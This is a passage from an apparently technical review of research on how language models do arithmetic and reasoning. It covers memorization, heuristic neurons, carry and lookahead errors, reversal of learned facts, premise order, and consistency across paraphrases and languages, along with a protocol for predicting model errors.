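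The larger models could therefore build on earlier examples instead of starting again. Huang and colleagues suggest that memorization can help a model learn a rule, because the model has to retain examples long enough to find what they have in common. A small model's failure on a rare task is thus weak evidence about a larger model. The finding also suggests why ordinary language models do better on common tasks than on rare ones, since a model may learn a general procedure for common tasks and never learn one for rare ones.

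### Memorizing and learning the same data

Most training data contains both general patterns and details that a model can only memorize. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, reproduced this mix with artificial languages. In one of their grammars, each rule has a usual form that applies 95% of the time and an alternative that applies 5% of the time, so the strings share a structure but each also reflects its own random choices. The researchers trained 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on such languages.

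Their measure compares two versions of a model, one trained on a particular string and one trained on everything else. The string counts as memorized once the first version predicts it better than the second version ever does. The score is:

memorization = (best loss without the string − loss with it) / best loss without the string

If the best loss without the string is 0.5 and the loss with it is 0.2, the score is 0.6. A model may be able to reproduce a sequence such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000 without having seen it, in which case the sequence's score would be close to zero.

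The usual way to detect memorization is to check whether a model reproduces a string almost perfectly. By that test, Mistral-7B memorized the most common of three strings after 6 epochs, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. By the new measure, it memorized the rarest first and the most common last. A common string shares more of its rules with other strings, so the model can predict it well without having seen it, and memorization takes longer to add anything.

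Bordt and Pawelczyk saw a similar effect in web text. They removed 1,000 passages from the training data, and the model still completed 74.4% of them word for word. Reproducing a training example is therefore weak evidence that the model stored it. Excluding whole templates, as Ye and colleagues did, is a stronger control than removing exact passages.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that models always memorized some strings before they reached their best performance on unseen ones. So a model that has memorized some of its training data may still be learning the rules behind it, and finding memorized answers to some items doesn't show how the model handles the rest.

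### Which findings carry over to larger models

Several of the findings from small networks have had some kind of test in models trained on web text:

| Finding in small networks | Test in models trained on web text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A network can move from stored answers to a clock procedure | Huang and colleagues, up to 4 billion parameters | Held in larger models when the task was frequent |
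| Small networks lose what they learn about rare tasks | Huang and colleagues, 4 million to 4 billion parameters | Held for the comparison task |
| Networks solve school problems longer than those in training | Bordt and Pawelczyk, 1.5 billion parameters | A few points above guessing |
| Networks plan which quantities they need | Bordt and Pawelczyk, one solution | Consistent, but without probes |
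| Restricted and excluded loss reveal a rule before accuracy does | None in these experiments | Unknown |
| Depth matters more than size for long problems | None in these experiments | Unknown |

Grokking has better evidence of carrying over than the other findings about rules, but the task was artificial. Each example was a fixed sequence of three tokens, while real arithmetic appears in many wordings. Huang and colleagues chose artificial tasks partly because that variety makes it hard to count how often a natural task occurs. Their results therefore don't show how many sums a model must read before it learns to add. When comparing model sizes, they also made modular addition more than 3,000 times as frequent as the comparison task, so a model might never learn the clock procedure for a task that is rare in ordinary text.

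Ye and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which made similar mistakes: they calculated unnecessary quantities or tried to calculate some too early. The researchers could not probe either model, so these mistakes may have had different causes. GPT-4 could not solve problems with 11 operations, even when the arithmetic was modulo 5, but it is now an old model and had seen only a few examples of the format.

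The largest model in the two web-text experiments has 4 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or much longer training. Neither experiment included the later training that teaches commercial models to follow instructions and reason at length. That training could add a procedure that the models did not learn in the first stage.

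## Predicting errors from the gaps in a set of heuristics

A model that answers 75 to 47 + 38 may have dropped a carry or misjudged the size of the answer. The two explanations predict different errors on other sums:

| Sum | Right answer | Dropped carry | Size misjudged by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 38 | 85 | 75 | 75 or 95 |
| 42 + 36 | 78 | No error | 68 or 88 |
| 74 + 62 | 136 | 36 | 126 or 146 |

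Dropping the carry from the units column makes the answer exactly 10 too low, and it can only happen in sums with a carry. Misjudging the size of the answer can make it too high or too low on any sum. An error on a sum without carries, or an answer that is 10 too high, therefore fits a misjudged size but not a dropped carry.

Suppose half the test sums have a carry from the units column, and size errors are equally common in every sum and in both directions. Then a quarter of size errors would be 10 too low on a sum with a carry. A noisy rule-follower also makes other slips, so suppose 80% of its errors are dropped carries, which make the answer 10 too low. Each error that is 10 too low on a sum with a carry then favors the rule-follower by a factor of 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2, and every other error favors the size explanation by a factor of 0.75 / 0.2 = 3.75. If eight out of ten errors are 10 too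 low on a sum with a carry, and the errors are independent, the combined ratio is about 780 to 1 for the rule-follower.

The size explanation covers only one way a heuristic ensemble can fail. In general, an ensemble should fail on inputs where its heuristics give too little support to the right answer. A set of such inputs is a *coverage gap*. Someone with a list of a model's heuristics could look for these gaps and predict the model's errors.

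### A list of one model's heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues came close to making such a list for Llama3-8B and repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used numbers from 0 to 300 and only problems with single-token answers.

Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the *circuit*, the subset of a model's components that accounts for its behavior on one task. They ran the model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 fell or that of 38 rose, the component mattered. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20. Blocks of neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. When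 they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept about 96% of the model's performance.

About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 1.5% of them, were enough to compute the answers. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operator. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when individual neurons became active, and sorted the patterns into types:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
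|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | Answers from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a given remainder | An even first number |
| Digit pattern | A number or the answer has certain digits | Answers ending in 64 |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | 85 − 85, where the neuron pushes toward 0 |
| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

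A program then compared all the prompts that fit a heuristic with an equal number of prompts that activated a neuron most. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, the program classified the neuron as an instance of the heuristic. It matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one heuristic.

A neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with answers from 150 to 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the scores of the numbers in that interval. A neuron for answers with a 5 in the tens place would narrow the 31 candidates to ten, and one for answers ending in 8 would leave only 158. Neurons that respond to just one of the two numbers often don't push toward any answer, but seem to pass information to later layers.

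To check that these neurons cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and by less on prompts that did not fit it. The model still got most of the prompts right because several unrelated heuristics support each answer, and because some neurons do not respond to every prompt that fits their heuristic. In a second experiment, they chose which neurons to switch off for each prompt, using only its numbers and the right answer. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not fit the prompt.

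These experiments are good evidence about how the model gets sums right, but weaker evidence about its errors, because Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly. GPT-J got 9% of subtractions right and Pythia 4%, so their subtraction circuits describe a small minority of the subtractions they attempted.

### Wrong answers had more heuristics, not fewer

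Llama3-8B correctly answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. To find out why it failed on the rest, Nikankin and colleagues took 50 prompts it had answered correctly and 50 it had not. They tested whether too few heuristics fit the failed prompts, or whether enough fit but pushed too weakly toward the right answer.

On average, the failed prompts had more matching neurons than the successful ones, but the total push toward the right answer was slightly weaker. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the failures came mainly from weak support for the right answer, not from a shortage of heuristics.

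So a tester can't predict this model's errors by listing its heuristics and looking for sums that few of them fit. The strength of the heuristics matters as well as their number, and even the strength of support for the right answer is only half of what decides the output. Suppose the heuristics add 7 points to the score of the right answer and 5 to that of its closest rival. The model answers correctly. On another prompt they add 9 points to the right answer and 10 to a rival, and the model gets it wrong despite stronger support for the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues added up only the push toward the right answer. A better definition of a coverage gap would use the margin:

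margin = support for the right answer − support for the strongest wrong answer

Prompts that fit many heuristics may also have more heuristics pushing toward neighboring numbers, which could explain why the failed prompts had more.

The sample is large enough to rule out only a big shortage. With 50 prompts in each group, the standard error of the difference between two averages is 0.2 standard deviations:

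√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

If failed prompts really had half a standard deviation fewer heuristics, a sample of this size would show them having more less than 1% of the time. A shortage of a tenth of a standard deviation could easily go undetected. With this sample size, a slight difference in total push could also be chance unless it is larger than about 0.4 standard deviations.

The mix of operators may also matter. If the prompts covered the four operators equally, the accuracies above imply that multiplications made up about half of the wrong answers but less than a quarter of the right ones. Multiplications may simply have more matching neurons than additions. Comparing failed and successful prompts within each operator would remove this problem.

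### Carries that travel too far

Errors are easier to predict when a model follows one specific procedure that stops short of the full rule. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a transformer with a single layer to add five-digit numbers. It saw 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums. The network writes its answer from left to right, so it has to choose the leading digits before it writes the units digit, although a carry from the units can change them. Quirke and Barez worked out how it chooses each digit:

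1. It adds the two digits in the column and keeps the last digit of the result.
2. It adds 1 if the next column to the right sums to 10 or more.
3. It adds 1 if the next column sums to exactly 9 and the column after that sums to 10 or more.

Digits further to the right have no effect. In 4,456 + 2,555, the hundreds digits sum to 9 and the tens digits to 10, so step 3 gives the correct thousands digit and the answer is 7,011. In 4,446 + 2,555, the hundreds and the tens both sum to 9, and the carry starts in the units. The procedure does not detect that carry, so it gives 6,001 instead of 7,001. Both sums have four-digit numbers and three carries, so a model that follows the general rule but makes random mistakes should get them wrong about equally often.

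Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then found it. The network had a low loss on short chains such as 45 + 55 and a high loss on longer ones such as 445 + 555. A second network, with different random starting values, a different training method and a different answer format, had the same weakness. The evidence is mostly training loss, which doesn't show whether the network's wrong answers match those the procedure would give. In their table of final losses, the type of sum that includes these chains has the lowest loss, though they warn that the figures are not very informative because some types are much more common than others.

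Random tests would rarely reveal the gap. Two random digits sum to 10 or more 45% of the time and to exactly 9 10% of the time. A long chain needs a carry followed by two columns that sum to 9, and in a five-digit sum it can start in any of three columns:

3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35%

A network that followed the procedure perfectly would therefore score almost 99% on random sums.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes a procedure that handles long carry chains. It sorts columns into those that definitely carry (6 + 7), those that definitely don't (2 + 3) and those that might (5 + 4), then settles the uncertain ones before writing the first digit. The failure on long chains is therefore specific to certain networks rather than common to all transformers that add.

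### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that language models trained on ordinary text follow an even shorter procedure, looking only one column ahead when they write a digit. For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the units carry. A model that looks one column ahead has to guess between 302 and 402. For 256 + 142, it has to guess between 398 and 498, even though that sum has no carries.

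They tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, using 100 three-digit sums of each of five kinds:

| Kind of sum | Example | Prediction | Mistral: first digit right | Gemma: first digit right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | Right | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | Right | 100% | 99% |
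| Tens sum to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | Guess | 77% | 81% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | Guess | 71% | 86% |

The last row is the most informative. Both models did badly on these sums, as one-digit lookahead predicts, even though the sums have no carries to drop. Ranking sums by their number of carries would put these among the easiest.

The fit is not exact. Guessing alone would give 50% on the last two rows, but the models scored between 71% and 86%. A model that knew the right carry in 54% of these sums and guessed on the rest would score 77%, so the models probably have some information about the units when they write the first digit.

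Baeumel and colleagues also predicted what happens when a model adds more than two numbers. The carry can then be larger than 1, so the next column leaves more cases open. They treated every possible column total as equally likely, although two digits sum to 9 far more often than they sum to 0. With random digits, when k numbers are added (up to ten), the next column leaves the carry uncertain in (k − 1)/10 of cases. A model that guesses in those cases is right half the time:

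accuracy = 1 − (k − 1)/20

| Numbers added | Their prediction | Prediction with random digits | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 70.8% | 83.9% |

The models saw one solved example before each problem, and the scores are again for the first digit. Baeumel and colleagues describe their prediction as an upper bound, but Gemma scores above it in all four rows. The falling scores are also weaker evidence than the results on the five kinds of sum, because a model that followed a general rule but made occasional mistakes would also do worse with more numbers.

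Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as one token, and it got the first digit right in 99% or 100% of the sums of each of the five kinds. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit sums, which it answers in two tokens. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when a carry started in the tens and passed through hundreds digits that summed to 9. But none of their three sets of six-digit sums included cases where the hundreds digits summed to 9 without a carry from the tens, so the Llama-3 result fits a dropped carry as well as limited lookahead.

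### The same weak point in larger models

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, classified the errors of seven systems, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sums of up to 100 digits. They asked for just the answer and used 100 sums at each length. Two kinds of error explained most of the failures:

- In a *close carry error*, the model carries from a column that sums to 9, or fails to carry from one that sums to 10. For example, it gives 10 + 19 an answer in the thirties, or 11 + 19 an answer in the twenties.
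- In a *misalignment error*, the model shifts one of the numbers by a few places before adding. An answer counts if its first six digits match the sum for some shift of up to ten places.

Together, these account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Most of Claude's were close carries, and most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments.

Bie and colleagues sorted the errors after seeing them, so some errors could have fit their rules by chance. They calculated that a random answer would match a misaligned sum only about 0.002% of the time. About one column in five sums to 9 or 10, so a random off-by-one error would fit the close-carry rule about one time in ten. Neither kind of error is likely to be an artifact of loose rules.

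Errors that cluster at column sums of 9 and 10 suggest that the model estimates whether the digits to the right add up to enough for a carry, and that the estimate fails when the total is close to 10. A model that dropped carries at random would drop them as often from columns that sum to 17 as from columns that sum to 10.

But in one respect, the errors also look like random mistakes in following a rule. Bie and colleagues assumed that a model errs with the same independent probability, p, at each close carry and never errs elsewhere. They took sums with exactly 15 close carries, set p from each model's error rate, and compared the predicted and actual positions of the first error. The two often matched closely, particularly for Gemma 3 27B, though several models erred less on the last close carry. A procedure with one unreliable step would produce this pattern, and so would an ensemble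 whose carry heuristics are weak near the limit.

### When two cues disagree

For tasks other than arithmetic, too, a tester can predict which items a set of heuristics should get wrong. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The exact method is to convert both lengths to the same unit. Two shortcuts are to prefer the larger number, which favors 110 cm, and to prefer the larger unit, which favors 1.2 m.

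They tested seven versions of the open models Qwen3 and Olmo 3. Accuracy fell as the two quantities got closer, which they measured on a logarithmic scale:

margin = log₁₀(1.10) − log₁₀(1.20) ≈ −0.04

We can't identify the mechanism from that drop, because a model that converted units with small errors would also fail on close comparisons. The cues disagree whenever two metric lengths in different units are close, since the lengths can be nearly equal only if the one with the smaller unit has the larger number.

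Sasaki and colleagues therefore asked which simple formula best predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other. They fitted each formula on 20,000 comparisons and tested it on 5,000 others. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B on metric lengths. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score near 0 means that the formula is little better than always predicting the average:

| What the formula uses | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
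|---|---|---|
| Margin between the quantities | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Exact differences in number and in unit | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The two crude cues beat the margin, which is the difficulty baseline. Their lead on close comparisons somewhat overstates their advantage, because the margin barely varies among those comparisons and so can't explain much. But the cues' score of 0.763 is informative in itself, because we wouldn't expect a model that converted both lengths with random errors to consistently favor the side with the larger unit or the larger number. When Sasaki and colleagues replaced the parts of the model's internal state that correspond to the two differences, its answers shifted in the predicted direction more reliably than when they replaced other quantities.

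Their formulas add the cues up, so they could miss ways in which cues interact. Sasaki and colleagues also tested only direct answers.

### The same wrong answers from different causes

Sasaki and colleagues found a similar pattern in all their models. Counting gives a warning against expecting this. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items each contained. The models failed in different ways:

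| Model | Accuracy on lengths 10, 12 and 14 minus accuracy on 11, 13 and 15 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40 points | A nearby even number |
| Gemma 2 27B | 24 points | A nearby even number |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5 points, possibly chance | 8, 9 or 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 points | Too low in 99% of its errors on common words |

On one version of the task, Qwen was right on every list of ten items but on only 5% of lists of eleven. No explanation based on length alone predicts this drop. The errors don't follow the number of tokens either. All seven models did better on lists of random letters and digits than on lists of common words, even though the random strings took about four times as many tokens.

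When the models answered wrongly, they usually seem to have had the right count. Probes trained by Ait Hou and colleagues recovered it from a model's internal state for 85% to 96% of the wrong answers. The errors therefore probably arose when the models turned the count into an answer, not because they lacked a heuristic for eleven items.

Qwen and Gemma 27B make the same visible error, but possibly through different mechanisms. When Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late block of neurons in each model, they repaired 20% of the errors on odd lengths in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B. In a wider test on Qwen, the same change fixed 84 answers and broke 182. The smaller Gemma 2 9B didn't make the even-number error at all, so predictions about errors have to be tested separately on each model, even within one family.

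### A protocol

A tester who suspects a particular procedure or set of heuristics can proceed as follows, with one-digit lookahead as the example:

1. Write the suspected method as a program that returns every answer it allows. For 147 + 255 it returns 302 and 402, and for 157 + 255 it returns only 412.
2. Adjust the program on one set of sums, then fix it, along with the expected error rates and the rules for scoring answers.
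3. Generate new sums, and pair each one that the program might get wrong with one that it should get right. Match the pairs on length, number of tokens and number of carries. The two sums in step 1 both have two carries. Add pairs without carries too, such as 156 + 142 and 146 + 142.
4. Choose a simple baseline that predicts errors from difficulty alone, such as the number of digits and carries.
5. Compare the two sets of predictions on the new sums, and repeat the whole test for each model.

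Suppose a model makes 24 errors on 100 new sums that the program might get wrong and 2 on 100 matched sums. The tester had predicted error rates of 25% and 2%. Because the sums are matched, the baseline assumes the same error rate for both groups, which the tester sets to the observed average of 13%. If the errors are independent, the log-likelihood is −64.9 for the program and −77.3 for the baseline, which gives a likelihood ratio of e^12.3, or more than 200,000 to 1, in favor of the program.

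The wrong answers provide a further test. The program allows only one wrong answer to 147 + 255, which is 302. A model that got one random digit of 402 wrong could give any of 26 three-digit numbers, so it would produce 302 less than 4% of the time. If most of the 24 errors are ones the program allows, random single-digit slips can't explain them.

The tester should report both the share of the model's errors that fall in the predicted set and the share of sums in that set that the model gets wrong, because a set can do well on one and badly on the other. In this example, the set contains 24 of the 26 errors, or 92%, but the model gets 76% of the sums in the set right. The 62.9% that Bie and colleagues report for GPT-5 is a rate of the first kind, the share of errors that fit the account. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with a particular sum needs the second rate.

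## Asking the same question in logically equivalent forms

Predicting a model's errors requires a guess about its method, such as one-digit lookahead, but comparing its answers to equivalent questions does not. The comparison sometimes doesn't require an answer key either. For example, 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 have the same answer, so a model that gives 85 for one and 75 for the other has made at least one mistake. If the model uses a single procedure for every form of a question, its answers should agree, and if it gets a question wrong in one form, it should also get it wrong in the others.

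Many changes of form leave the problem itself the same:

| Change | One form | Equivalent form |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | What is 47 plus 38? | How much do 47 and 38 make together? |
| Swapped operands | 47 + 38 = | 38 + 47 = |
| Reversed relation | Amy is in front of Bob | Bob is behind Amy |
| Negation | Is 85 larger than 78? | Is it false that 85 is larger than 78? |
| Reordered premises | If A then B. If B then C. | If B then C. If A then B. |
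| Another language | What is half of 90? | Was ist die Hälfte von 90? |
| Symbols, words or code | 47 + 38 = | Ann has 47 pens and buys 38 more. How many does she have? |
| Producing or checking | What is 47 + 38? | Is 47 + 38 equal to 85? |

Negating a question reverses the expected answer, so the tester has to reverse the model's answer to the negated form before comparing the two. Random guessing also gets about half of yes/no questions right when the model only has to check a sum, but almost none when it has to produce the sum itself.

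### How much agreement to expect

Suppose a model answers 80% of items correctly in each of two forms. The two scores alone don't determine how often it is right in both:

| How the failures fall | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same items | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Independently | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Never on the same item | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The 64% is 0.8 × 0.8. A result above it seems to show that the two forms share a mechanism, but some items are simply harder than others, and this raises agreement too. Suppose half the sums are short and the model always gets them right, while the other half are long and it gets 60% of them right in each form. Its score is still 80%. If failures on the long sums are independent, then:

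both right = 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 68%

The extra four points come entirely from length. To correct for this, the tester can group items by length, carries and number of tokens, multiply the two scores within each group, and average the products.

Grouping misses any source of difficulty that the tester hasn't thought of, so it helps to add a second baseline by asking each question twice in the same form. The two answers can differ because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. If the model is right both times on 75% of items when the form stays the same and on 74% when it changes, changing the form hardly matters. If the second figure is 68%, the model's results on the two forms are related only through the difficulty of the items.

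A model that applies one general rule to two equivalent forms of a question, but makes random errors, will fail on different items each time. A model that uses one set of narrow heuristics for both forms will fail on the same items, the ones its heuristics don't cover. Failures on the same items in both forms are therefore evidence that one mechanism handles both, but not that the mechanism is a rule.

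Yes/no questions add guessing to the problem. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described lines of 4 to 1,024 people by stating who was in front of whom, then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. A second version of each problem reversed some of the statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original version and 72.0% on the other, which looks stable, but on a third of the problems it got only one version right. Two simple accounts predict the following for a model that scores 71% on both:

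| | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 50.4% | 41.2% | 8.4% |
| Model solves the same 42% in both versions and guesses the rest | 56.5% | 29.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.6% | 32.9% | 12.6% |

GPT-5-mini is closer to the second account. Much of its disagreement could come from guessing on problems it couldn't solve in either version. Questions with open answers, such as sums, give a clearer result, because two guesses rarely match.

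A model that prefers one answer will also agree with itself by chance. Jiang and Zhai correct for this using q, the share of "yes" answers:

expected agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In a test that replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of", GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original questions, although the right answer was "yes" for only half. At a 78% "yes" rate in both versions, two unrelated answers would match 66% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers on 75.3% of the eight-person problems, but its agreement, corrected for chance matches and averaged over all problem lengths, was zero.

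### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

A model that has learned a fact in one direction can fail almost completely when asked for it in reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same direction. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked with the name. It also failed in reverse on facts learned with the name first, giving the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Adding other facts in both directions to the training data didn't help.

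Models could easily reverse the fact when it was in the prompt, but not when they had only learned it in training. This is what we would expect if they had stored answers that work only in the forms they have seen.

Tests on real facts gave a similar but less clean result. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues asked the second question only about parents that GPT-4 had already named, so the two percentages have different denominators. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private people, although earlier Llama models without such training had the same weakness. Parents' names probably appear less often in text than those of their famous children, which may explain part of the gap.

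Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, repeated the experiment with smaller open models and added multiple-choice questions with four options. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct scored as follows when the question contained the description and the answer was the name:

| Order in the training sentences | Producing the name | Choosing the name from four |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 2.7% | 78.3% |
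| Description first | 86.1% | 31.4% |

In the first row, the model couldn't produce a name that it could usually recognize. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had trouble with recalling facts backward, rather than with understanding that the two directions are equivalent. In the second row, the model could produce the name unaided but did little better than guessing when the name was among the options. When the researchers asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, most of these facts started from a name. Starting from a name retrieves little when the model learned the fact with the description first. Both rows describe the same model, which learned some facts in each order. A tester who only asked it to produce names would conclude that it knew the second set of facts and not the first, and one who used only multiple-choice questions would conclude the opposite.

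Wang and Sun (2025) also found evidence that the network's design doesn't rule out reversal. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, they gave every person and relation its own single symbol instead of a name made up of several tokens. Ordinary transformers then learned to reverse facts seen in only one direction. The average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Wang and Sun suggest that with ordinary names, a network represents a person differently when it reads the name and when it predicts it, and fails to connect the two. On this account, the model's answers to the two forms disagree because of how it represents people, not because it lacks a rule.

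Training can also remove the disagreement between the two directions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on a reversed task for GLM and 0% for Llama, and attributes much of the difference to their training objectives. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed word order, keeping units such as names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. But these models may have stored each fact twice, in which case their answers would agree even if they had no procedure for turning one direction into the other.

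### The order of the premises

In logic, the order of the premises has no effect on what follows from them. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested four models on problems made of facts and if-then rules about invented words. The models had to write out a proof, and it counted only if every step was valid. With 12 rules, the scores were:

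| Model | Rules in the order of the proof | Four other orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% to 84.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 57.5% to 74.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% to 2.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0% to 0.5% |

This is not yet evidence against a rule, because a solver can work through rules listed in proof order in a single pass but has to search the list at every step if the order is different. People also prefer proof order. The types of error are more informative. GPT-4-turbo invented a fact in 1.5% of the problems in proof order and in 10% to 12.5% of the reordered problems. Chen and colleagues explain that models tend to use rules in the order listed, and may make up the fact a rule needs when it doesn't apply yet. A careful solver that was only bad at searching would more often give up than invent a fact, but GPT-4-turbo gave up in 0% to 10.5% of the reordered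 problems.

Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 school problems from GSM8K, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. Their percentages imply that it solved 21 problems only in the original order and one only in the new order. Part of this gap is built into the test, because they found the new orders by running a program that tried one after another until a model failed. The lopsided result is therefore weaker evidence of a systematic dependence on order than it would normally be. The logic problems don't have this flaw, because Chen and colleagues generated their orders without looking at any model's answers.

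Later reasoning models are also sensitive to order. According to *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ-32B lost 6.7 points on puzzles about family relations and 3.7 on seating puzzles when the clues were shuffled. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that shuffling had an effect on every kind of problem it tested, but on one kind it helped. The paper suggests that listing related clauses side by side had led the models to commit to a wrong structure too early. This improvement is better evidence of a heuristic than a loss of accuracy, because difficulty in searching wouldn't by itself make a shuffled list easier.

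In Jiang and Zhai's test, by contrast, shuffling alone changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Reversing all the statements lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11.2 for GPT-5. These models may handle order better than those of 2024, but the questions also make order easier to handle, because they always concern the two ends of the line and a single premise settles the answer. If Amy is at one end and in front of anyone, she is in front of everyone. As Jiang and Zhai point out, a model that uses this shortcut will give the same answer in any order without following the chain of premises.

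Written reasoning removed most of the disagreement on lines of up to 1,024 people. GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to 79.2% of pairs without reasoning and to 99.4% with high reasoning effort. On a separate set of problems with 2,048 people, even with high reasoning effort, it scored 94.0% on the original version and 65.0% on the other. That set also presented the problems differently, so length may not be the only cause of the gap.

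### New wordings, answer options and languages

Models also change some of their answers to ordinary benchmark questions when the questions are reworded. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, a model's answer varied across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

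Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51. The six weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as we would expect if each always picked the same option number. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent without having any procedure for working out the answer.

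Most models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions. The models may have memorized the public wording of the originals. Some paraphrases may also have lost information, since GPT-4o mini wrote them and the researchers had not yet checked them by hand.

How consistently a model answers depends as much on the kind of change made to the prompt as on the model. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four families of open models gave their most common answer when the prompt changed. On questions with a right answer, the share was 0.938 for paraphrases, 0.943 for logically equivalent instructions and 0.485 for reordered answer options. On questions about opinions and values, the corresponding shares were 0.888, 0.928 and 0.328.

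The option-order figure may overstate inconsistency. Kamal and colleagues describe how they translated replaced labels back to the original options before comparing answers, but they don't say whether they did the same for shuffled options. If they compared letters, a model that always chose the correct answer would look inconsistent whenever its letter changed. Asking for open-ended answers avoids this problem. Opinion questions can't show whether a model follows a rule, because no procedure determines their answers.

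Changing the language produces more disagreement than changing the wording. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, gave open models the same 250 school problems in 11 languages. Qwen2.5-7B solved 91.6% in English and 16.4% in Swahili, while Llama3.1-70B solved 93.6% and 83.2%. The arithmetic is the same in both languages, so Qwen probably failed because it couldn't read the Swahili or reason in it. Taking the most common answer across all 11 languages raised Aya-expanse-32B's accuracy to 90.8%, from 86.0% in English alone. Voting wouldn't have helped if the model had given the same wrong answers in every language.

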